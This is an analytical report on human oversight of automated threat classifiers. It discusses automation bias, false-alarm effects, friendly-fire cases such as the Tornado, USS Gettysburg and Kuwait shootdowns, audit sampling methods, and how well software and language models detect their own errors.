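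Boysen said the soldiers were certain that they had fired at drones, in a completely different direction from the airliner. He added that their bullets could rise to about 1,900 metres, while the airliner was at 2,100 metres and never came closer than about 2,700 metres. The range figures are good evidence that the passengers were not in danger, but no evidence of what the soldiers were aiming at, because a person who thinks an object is 200 metres away will fire at it even if it is actually out of range. Firing in a completely different direction would mean that they were not aiming at the airliner, but that account comes from the soldiers themselves.

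Descriptions of the target don't settle it either. According to MTV Uutiset, documents seen by DR describe a fixed-wing object with a propeller and white, red and green lights, which also fits the airliner. Witnesses told the military that the object filled most or all of their rifle sights. To fill a sight that shows about eight degrees of the view, an object 150 metres away would have to be some 20 metres wide. The airliner, at 2,700 metres, would have filled less than a tenth of the sight. The reported size therefore fits neither the airliner nor a small drone.

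If the military's time for the first sighting still stands, the flight-tracking check and the shots happened within about three minutes of each other. Either a drone appeared just as the airliner flew over, or the people who fired did not connect the result of the check with what they saw. The military has since concluded that it needs equipment to measure distance and record what its soldiers see. Either capability would have helped here, but so would a rule against firing until the person with the flight tracker has answered.

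### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A correct review can also fail to stop the response, as happened at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert's software, which was scanning the school's security cameras for guns, flagged a student holding a crumpled crisp packet.

The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal had received the alert but did not know it had been cancelled. She contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the 16-year-old, searched him and found no weapon. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, since the software was meant to pass possible threats quickly to people for verification.

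That defence holds for the software and the reviewers, but not for how the school used them. The reviewers had a veto and used it correctly, but the alert had already reached someone who could call the police on her own. Nothing required her to check whether the review had finished.

The risk that someone misses a cancellation grows with the number of people who receive the alert. If five people receive it and each has a 95% chance of seeing the cancellation in time, there is a 23% chance that at least one misses it. Schools could remove this risk by sending the alert only to reviewers until they confirm it, but this would cause a short delay when the gun is real. A school that won't accept the delay can have the police dispatcher ask for the reviewers' verdict while officers are on their way.

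A counter-drone unit has the same problem when the reviewer, the control tower and the weapon crew use separate channels. Permission to fire could expire after, say, 30 seconds unless the reviewer renews it. A crew that missed a cancellation would then hold fire once its permission expired.

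## Whether reviewers trust the system the right amount

A reviewer with enough time and good evidence can still decide badly by trusting the classifier too much or too little. Overtrust means depending on a system more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust means depending on it less. Automation bias is a form of overtrust. The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

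A reviewer can trust an alarm system too much in one way and too little in another, because the system provides information both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A guard who runs outside at every alarm and also watches the sky between alarms shows high compliance and low reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested whether the two behaviours are independent, which matters to a designer who wants to correct one without affecting the other.

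### What each kind of error should do to trust

Compliance should depend on the classifier's precision, and reliance on how often unflagged tracks are harmless. The ten invented tracks used earlier to explain thresholds show how these two rates can differ.

| Threshold (invented data) | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 9 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
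| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

As the threshold falls, reviewers should trust alarms less and the absence of an alarm more. In theory, then, false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting on an alarm), and misses should reduce only reliance (assuming there is no threat when no alarm sounds).

When threats are rare, a reviewer may be right to think that any given alarm is almost certainly false. In the earlier example with one threat among 10,000 tracks a day, about one alarm in 106 is correct, and about one unflagged track in 198,000 is a threat. But the reviewer should still check every alarm, because with the runway costs used earlier, a $20,000 check is worthwhile whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 0.04%. Good compliance here means starting the check promptly without assuming that the label is correct.

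### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment on a task close to this one. They asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, whether a pictured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In five practice rounds, participants learned after each answer whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to answer, and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were obscured.

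After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The instructions described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right only half the time, so it contradicted their first answer in about half of the rounds, regardless of their skill. If they switched only when contradicted, they followed the contradicting advice nearly half the time, though it was no more accurate than guessing. They couldn't have known the advice was that poor, and they had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. The 23% therefore shows how much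 advice sways people who are unsure, and only some of that effect is bias.

The differences between groups are more informative. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Their model predicted that people with the lowest combined score would switch 20% of the time after AI advice. The predicted rate peaked at 25% among people who scored slightly higher, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. They interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident in their knowledge. However, the estimate for the top of the scale is based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum.

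Skill at the task also mattered. After AI advice, participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, mostly among people who already trusted AI. The advice described this way was no more accurate.

Participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice on the ground that fairly junior personnel, not senior officials, identify aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) later found a sample from the US Military Academy better calibrated in its views of AI, and less prone to automation bias, than the general public. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and attributes the lower risk to training in decision-making and in AI.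 But the academy also selects its students, so some of the difference may have existed before training. If the result holds, the nine-country figures probably overstate how easily bad advice would sway a trained crew.

Neither comparison provides much evidence about reliance. Horowitz and Kahn's participants received advice every few seconds, whereas a counter-drone operator may watch a screen for hours without an alert.

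### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Laboratory studies mostly find that false alarms make people less willing to act on later alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target on track while watching for system faults with help from an automated monitor. The monitor's misses lowered only reliance, the students' trust that silence meant no fault. Its false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance, their readiness to respond to an alarm, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. This contradicts the theory that false alarms affect only compliance. Students who had seen the monitor flag nonexistent faults apparently lost confidence in its silences as well as its alarms.

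In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared four groups of people flying simulated drones. One group had no automated monitor, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one set to make false alarms and the other to make misses. Participants also had to complete a mission and search the ground, and the researchers tracked where they looked. False alarms mainly affected how people responded to alerts, while misses affected how closely they watched the raw readings, which fits the distinction between compliance and reliance.

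Student pilots behaved similarly with displays of nearby traffic. In the experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they complied less with alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms, while their performance on the flying task improved. Ignoring a poor alarm can therefore be a sensible use of attention, provided that missing a real one would not do too much harm.

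Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found a different result among working air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, they examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. About 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, delayed responses to true alerts, or losses of separation.

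The most likely reason for the difference is that controllers did not depend on the alert. They often acted before it sounded, because their job is to watch the same aircraft on the same display. Students in a laboratory have a competing task and little other information. A false conflict alert is also easy to understand, since it usually concerns two real aircraft that are near each other. An alarm set off by a gull gives the operator much less reason to take the next alarm seriously.

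The field result also comes from a fairly precise alarm. 53% of its alerts were true, too many for a professional to ignore. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months as false. Only 0.6% were real, which is close to the precision of the invented drone classifier. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 53% precision is poor evidence that controllers would stay alert at 0.6%.

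Other estimates of false alerts need care because researchers define false alerts differently. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. This method may count an alert as a nuisance because a controller wrongly ignored it, which is the behaviour that researchers studying the cry-wolf effect are trying to detect.

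The field study also compared facilities instead of changing the false-alert rate at any of them. A busy centre might have both more false alerts and more experienced staff, and that experience could hide the damage false alerts do. The laboratory results are probably the better guide for counter-drone crews, because the alarm is often their first notice of an object and many of them have other duties.

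### Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose established practice was to use the automatic settings by default.

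In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, was not working. As the Tornado descended, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had.

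The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly flights that other units had.

A 2005 US Defense Science Board task force report on Patriot's performance found that its operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in range of so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

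These findings support a charge of overtrust against the organisation more than against the crew that fired on the Tornado. Automation bias involves disregarding evidence that the machine is wrong, and the inquiry suggests that the crew had almost no such evidence. A better-calibrated crew might have asked how often the software mistook a friendly jet for a missile, but nobody had trained this crew to ask that.

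### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, as the jet prepared to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had just attacked the carrier's group with missiles and drones. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Gettysburg also fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

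The Navy's investigators found that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently throughout the cruise and that its Link 16 data link, which shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment problems. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem behind the IFF faults affected other ships too.

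The crew also made serious mistakes. Key members skipped steps that should have prevented the shot, and the crew either ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. They had little practice with the rest of the group. The ship had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire.

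The most instructive failure was that the crew on watch did not know IFF was down, because earlier reports of the fault had not gone up the chain of command properly. An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose a working IFF system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If the odds were 1 to 10 beforehand, they become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the equipment is dead, a missing reply is not evidence of a missile, and the probability stays at 9%. A crew that believed the equipment was working would correctly calculate 91% from that false belief and be ready to fire at a friendly aircraft.

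The public accounts don't show whether software or a person first labelled the jet a missile, so the case is better evidence of misplaced trust in a faulty sensor than of automation bias towards a classifier's label.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters at about 7 am on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in September, still listed the three as friendly-fire losses.

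The other reported details are preliminary. Three people who knew of the inquiry's early findings told The Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Reuters could not verify this, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Separate sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected a Kuwaiti aircraft. It was unclear whether the American jets had IFF switched on. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a missing IFF reply doesn't justify firing, and that a pilot who gets no reply should identify the aircraft by eye.

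Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. Iran has an obvious interest in the story, and the men placed the raid on the second day of the war, which may not match the time of the shootdown.

An attack the previous day may have had more influence. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. They had been sheltering since 7 am, and at about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear". The drone hit about 20 minutes later. An Army review found that radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had relied on the absence of an alarm,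 as their commanders had told them to.

The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relayed an account from a Wall Street Journal source that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar showed the American jets approaching. A recent missed threat could well make people act on weaker evidence, though nobody has shown that this happened here. Nobody has reported that a classifier gave the pilot a wrong label either, so the case isn't yet evidence for or against automation bias.

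| Incident | Machine | Person | Link between them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad; jet's IFF not working | Crew accepted the label within about a minute | No wider air picture; no training on false alarms | Official findings |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data-link faults | Skipped steps; no response to ceasefire calls | Crew unaware that IFF was down | Official findings, partly redacted |
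| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | One pilot reportedly fired three missiles | IFF status unclear | Preliminary |

### Remedies for misplaced trust

Some designers replace the simple alarm with a graded one that shows how likely a threat is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people track a target while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. Graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their load. But the experiment with student pilots found no benefit from three levels of alert over two. However many levels a display has, its accuracy depends on its calibration, and a score that isn't corrected for the rarity of threats will encourage overtrust.

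A reviewer can also see how often past alarms were right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave participants in a simulated battle an aid whose output was either "friend" or "unknown". Those who knew the aid's reliability relied on "unknown" more appropriately than those who didn't. This is encouraging for cases such as the Gettysburg's, since a missing IFF reply is a kind of "unknown". But the reliability figure has to be specific. A reviewer couldn't tell from a site-wide precision of 1% that the classifier flags 40% of authorised drones, as in an earlier example. The figure must also be current, with a prominent warning when a sensor fails.

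Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the label should stop the label from shaping it. Horowitz and Kahn can't show whether this works, because all their participants judged first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) did compare people who answered first with people who didn't, in a study of advice about the nutritional content of meals. Designs that forced people to think, including one that required an answer before the advice appeared, reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people liked these designs less.

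The same remedy, having reviewers judge before they see the system's label, can produce undertrust. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first seems to weaken the AI's influence without helping people tell good advice from bad. It is still useful because it provides separate evidence, whereas a reviewer who agrees after seeing the label may only be repeating it. Airport staff deciding whether to keep a runway closed usually have time to collect that evidence, but a crew facing a missile may not.

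Planted test cases counter reviewers' tendency to stop looking for what rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security equipment inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners practised. For a counter-drone crew, the most useful planted cases would include authorised drones falsely labelled "threat", because a crew that sees only planted threats will learn to confirm every threat label.

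The best direct evidence that such practice reduces overtrust comes from a small study. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Participants who met a few wrong recommendations in training later checked the adviser's diagnoses more thoroughly, but this did not remove the risk of following a wrong one. In live operations, planted cases may lead an operator to dismiss a strange but real track as a test. The system must also block any response to a planted track before it reaches a weapon or closes a runway.

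Reviewers could learn how much to trust the system from feedback on real outcomes, but that feedback is scarce and biased. If a reviewer dismisses an alarm and nothing happens, the dismissal looks right even if a hostile drone flew past. If a crew destroys an object over the sea, nobody may ever learn what it was. Other cases, like the one at Copenhagen Airport, stay unresolved even after a long investigation. Reviewers who learn only from the cases that happen to be resolved will misjudge their own accuracy, so an organisation has to follow up some dismissed alarms deliberately. None of the experiments described here tested outcome feedback for people who review aircraft alarms, so it remains a reasonable proposal without direct support.

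### Is the reviewer there to take the blame?

Sceptics argue that an organisation may keep a human reviewer mainly so that someone can be blamed when the machine errs. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, added that people are mostly bad at the oversight such policies demand, so a reviewer's presence can make a flawed system seem acceptable.

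The Gettysburg case partly fits this account. Investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to fire. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes their judgment that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent." They also wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown.

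However, the investigators thought the captain could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his crew's weaknesses, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The Navy said it had taken action against all the operators involved. It also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system, and started 15 training initiatives, TWZ reported, so it did not treat one man's error as the whole problem. But it redacted the names and any punishments, so outsiders cannot judge whether it shared the blame fairly. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, by contrast, the Navy's inquiry found no culpable conduct by anyone.

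Removing blame altogether would probably make reviewers less careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding reviewers accountable for checking the evidence, but not punishing them for a result that no check could have changed.

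Reviewers can correct a false alarm only if their organisation gives them the means to change the result. They need more time than a check takes on a busy night. They need the sensor data behind the label, a list of friendly and authorised flights, and a clear warning when IFF or a data link is down. They also need authority to reject the label or cancel a response without first persuading a superior, and without harming their careers if a careful rejection proves wrong. European law requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, but a reviewer with ten seconds and no second source of information can make little use of that ability.

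Reviewers' decisions can show whether they have this power. In the example with about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real threat, a reviewer who confirmed 90 alarms in a day would not be exercising judgement. The fault might lie with the reviewer or with a manager who allowed 20 seconds for each check. If a confirmation leads to firing on a lawful aircraft, the reviewer should answer for ignoring evidence that was available in time. Whoever left a flight list missing, a known fault unrepaired or an impossible deadline in place is responsible for that failure.

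## How a system audits its own decisions

In a self-audit, a system or the organisation running it routinely checks its own past decisions and scores. The audit needs a record of what the software, the reviewer and any manager did, because without one nobody can tell which of them was at fault for a false alarm. It has to cover ordinary days as well as accidents, because most mistakes do no visible harm.

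### The steps of an audit

1. For every track, including those it dismisses, the system logs the sensor data, the score, the model version, the threshold in force and what any person did about it.
2. Staff establish what each alarm really was.
3. They do the same for a random sample of dismissed tracks.
4. An analyst recomputes error rates and calibration from the checked tracks.
5. The organisation watches for drift, meaning changes in the tracks or scores that could make old measurements unreliable.
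6. After every change to the sensors, the model or the settings, engineers rerun recorded cases and compare the new labels with the old ones.
7. Managers change a threshold only for a reason that they write down.

The log must include raw sensor data as well as scores, because engineers can't test a new model on old scores. If storing everything costs too much, the system can keep the raw data for every alarm and for a random share of dismissed tracks, chosen before anyone knows which tracks will matter. In the United States, staff must also finish checking within the usual 180-day limit on keeping intercepted communications.

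To establish what caused an alarm, reviewers need evidence that the classifier did not use, such as a recovered drone, an owner's flight record or later camera footage. As in live review, they should judge before they see the classifier's label, and they need the option to answer "unresolved". If 1,000 alarms include 20 confirmed threats, 900 confirmed harmless objects and 80 unresolved cases, precision is between 2% and 10%. An agency can report the higher figure by counting all the unresolved cases as threats.

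### Why checking only the alarms misleads

Suppose a hypothetical system follows 100,000 tracks and raises 1,000 alarms, of which 20 turn out to be real threats. An auditor who checks only the alarms can correctly calculate a precision of 2%, but won't find any threats among the tracks the system dismissed. A careless auditor would then report that the detection rate, the share of threats that the system flags, is 100%.

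If staff check a random 1,000 of the 99,000 dismissed tracks and find one threat, they would estimate 99 misses, because each sampled track represents 99 dismissed tracks. The system would then have caught 20 of about 119 threats, a detection rate of about 17%.

A single threat is weak evidence for that estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for one case in 1,000 runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. Among 99,000 tracks, that means about 3 to 550 misses, so the detection rate could be as high as about 89% or as low as 4%. The sample disproves the claim of 100% detection, but it is too small to show whether the system catches most threats or very few.

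Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and want to know how many relevant ones they missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned that a small sample of the rejected documents may contain nothing relevant, which would make the search look perfect. In one of his examples the true detection rate was 25%, but the average estimate was 31%. He also pointed out that people who evaluate their own work have a perverse incentive to check fewer documents. In the drone example, if there were 99 misses, a sample of 1,000 dismissed tracks would contain none of them about 37% of the time. An auditor who sampled only 100 would find none about 90% of the time and would then report a detection rate of 100%.

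A stated margin of error can hide how little a sample shows about missed threats. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of companies that sell document-search software, explains that "±2% at a 95% confidence level" often means only that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400. A 2% margin on the 99,000 dismissed tracks is 1,980 tracks, 20 times the estimated number of misses. A buyer should ask for the number of threats found in the sample and the confidence interval for the detection rate.

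Focusing checks on the tracks where misses are likely gives a better estimate of missed threats for the same number of checks. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* for social media platforms that need to know how many illegal posts their software overlooks. The auditor divides the dismissed items into groups by score, samples each group and weights the results by group size. Suppose 90 of the 99 missed threats are among the 4,000 dismissed tracks with the highest scores. Checking 400 of those tracks and 600 of the other 95,000 would cut the typical error of the estimate from about 99 misses to about 48. If the scores are unrelated to where the misses are, the estimate is still right on average but less precise than one from a simple random sample.

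Reviewers' mistakes matter more when they check tracks the system did not flag than when they check its alarms. If they wrongly call 0.5% of harmless tracks threats, they will record about five false misses in a sample of 1,000 that contains one real miss. Two people should therefore judge each track separately, and a third should examine any track that either of them calls a threat.

The analyst also has to weight the results before recomputing calibration. Staff in the example checked every alarm but only one in 99 dismissed tracks, so each sampled dismissal has to count 99 times. They found 21 threats in the 2,000 tracks they checked, or about 1%, but the weighted estimate is about 119 threats in 100,000 tracks, or 0.12%. An analyst who forgot the weights would overstate the base rate almost ninefold and calibrate the scores to that inflated rate.

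### Drift, replay and new thresholds

A sudden rise in alarms is easy to notice. If a site averages 100 a day and alarms arrive independently, a day with 160 is almost certainly not due to chance. It might mean a new gull colony, a faulty radar or more drones, and staff have to check some of the tracks to find out which. A steady count can also mislead, because the number of alarms may barely change if smugglers switch to a drone that the classifier labels "bird".

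Software can look for drift without correct labels, for example by tracking how often several models disagree. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that some methods for estimating errors this way assume that unfamiliar data make a model worse, so they also flag harmless changes. After such a warning, an auditor should check more tracks from that period before anyone retrains the model.

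Replaying old cases through a changed system shows how it would have classified them. Suppose a new model corrects 30 false alarms but misses two threats that the old one caught. Its overall accuracy goes up, so engineers will notice the two misses only if they compare the models case by case. They should also withhold some recorded cases from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test. Replay is limited to the data collected at the time. A different score might have led an operator to point a camera at the object, but the old recording won't contain that footage.

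When managers change a threshold, they should record the evidence for the change, how many more false alarms or misses they expect, and when they will check. Without this record, they can easily lower the threshold after a miss and raise it after an embarrassing false alarm, reacting to one case each time. Unexplained changes also make it hard to correct a mistake later, as happened with the Danish army's timeline for the shots at Borris.

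### DroneShield-AI, before and after its audit

In *DroneShield-AI*, Bayizere (2026) gives an unusually candid audit of his own work on a cheap drone detector that combines a radio receiver, microphones and a camera. He is an independent researcher in Kigali, Rwanda, and released the paper as a preprint, before other experts had reviewed it. In the first version, he claimed that the combined sensors were 96.1% accurate with a 3.2% false-alarm rate. For the second version, he finished building the system and tested the three detectors on real public recordings.

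| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors combined | 96.1% accurate, 3.2% false alarms | No figure possible |
| Radio | 94.3% accurate | Missed 13 of 1,776 drone windows; flagged 14 of 384 background windows |
| Sound | 81% to 92% accurate, depending on noise | 98.1% accurate, but a very simple method reached 93.3% |
| Camera | Detection score of 0.81 | Detection score of 0.88; false-alarm rate unknown |
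| Predicted position after 30 seconds | Off by 6.8 metres | Off by 91.5 metres |

Bayizere warns that the old and new rows are not directly comparable, because they come from different data and tests. The position errors come from simulated flights in both versions.

He could not report a combined accuracy because the radio, sound and camera recordings came from three unrelated collections. The sensors had never observed the same object at the same time, so there was no correct answer to score a combined decision against. The first version had nevertheless reported a confidence interval of 95.2% to 97.0% for its 96.1% figure. An interval that narrow can reassure readers even when the test does not resemble real use.

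The camera's false-alarm rate is unknown because all 2,200 test images contained a drone. The radio detector gave 14 false alarms in 384 background windows, a rate of 3.6% with a 95% interval of about 2% to 6%. This looks close to the original 3.2% but doesn't confirm it, because the earlier figure was for all the sensors together. The test set had more than four drone windows for every background window. If only one window in 1,000 contained a drone, about 2.7% of the radio detector's alarms would be correct.

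The drone noises and the other noises in the sound test came from different collections, so software could score well by recognising the style of recording. Bayizere noticed this when a method using only four simple measurements was right 93.3% of the time. Any auditor can run the same check by comparing the real method with a trivial one. If the trivial method does nearly as well, the test is probably too easy.

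The most dangerous error was in the code that combined the sensors' results. It calculated a threat score by weighting radio at 0.35, sound at 0.25, the camera at 0.30 and context, such as the time of day, at 0.10. Each detector sent a label and its confidence in that label. When the label was "no drone", the code still treated the confidence as evidence of a drone. Given background noise, all three detectors correctly returned "no drone", but the combined score was 0.68. That is in the "critical" band of 0.65 to 0.85, for which the design prescribes an emergency protocol and immediate response units.

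The fault made the threat score rise as the detectors became more certain that there was no drone. If each detector was 75% confident that there was no drone and the context score was zero, the faulty code would calculate 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The correct calculation uses the 25% probability of a drone and gives about 0.23, which is in the lowest band. If all three detectors were completely sure that there was no drone, the faulty score would be 0.90, enough to trigger the top band, "swarm critical".

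Bayizere found the fault while testing how the combined sensors performed when their errors were correlated, and fixed it by having each detector send the probability that a drone is present. The tests also showed that combining the sensors helped very slightly if their errors were independent and did some harm if the errors were strongly correlated. Replaying an hour of empty sky after each software change would catch this kind of fault with little effort.

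The alert thresholds are still the original design values, which Bayizere labels uncalibrated. Calibrating them requires synchronized recordings of the same place from a radio receiver, microphones and a camera, covering drones, birds, aircraft and bad weather. Someone would then have to identify each object recorded. He concludes that more programming cannot replace those recordings.

These corrections are fairly credible because they count against their author, and he has published the code so that others can repeat the tests. But he was checking his own work, and he left the old claims in place beside the new notes. The conclusion still reads "rigorous evaluation confirms" the 96.1%. In the original text, he also claims that every comparison between versions of the system was significant at the 0.005 level, although an outside reader can spot within a few minutes that the table includes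 a result of 0.038.

### Can software detect its own mistakes?

Checking tracks by hand is slow, so developers look for warning signs that software can calculate. Two models may give different answers, or one model's answer may change when someone slightly alters the input, for example by brightening an image. A language model can also generate a confidence rating for its answer or a critique of it.

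Researchers often grade such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Most of the recent evidence comes from tests on exam questions and everyday photographs, so it is more useful for learning how these checks fail than for predicting their error rates on aircraft.

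Consistent answers are more likely to be correct, but checking for consistency misses most errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave two advanced language models financial questions, then altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or shuffling the answers. About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. But because most answers were highly consistent, they still accounted for 60% of all errors. In more than three-quarters of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. An aircraft classifier would probably also consistently misclassify a balloon that looks like a drone from every angle.

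Checking an answer by asking the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two smaller language models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement across repeated attempts separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.54. A measure of how the final layer spread the remaining probability over other possible words did better, at 0.69 to 0.73, but that is still a weak basis for deciding which confident labels to trust.

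Using a different company's model to audit a system's decisions helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others also overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

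Majority votes lose accuracy for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An auditor has good reason to look at a case when models disagree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

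Models vary widely in how accurately they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence. The best two scored about as well as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

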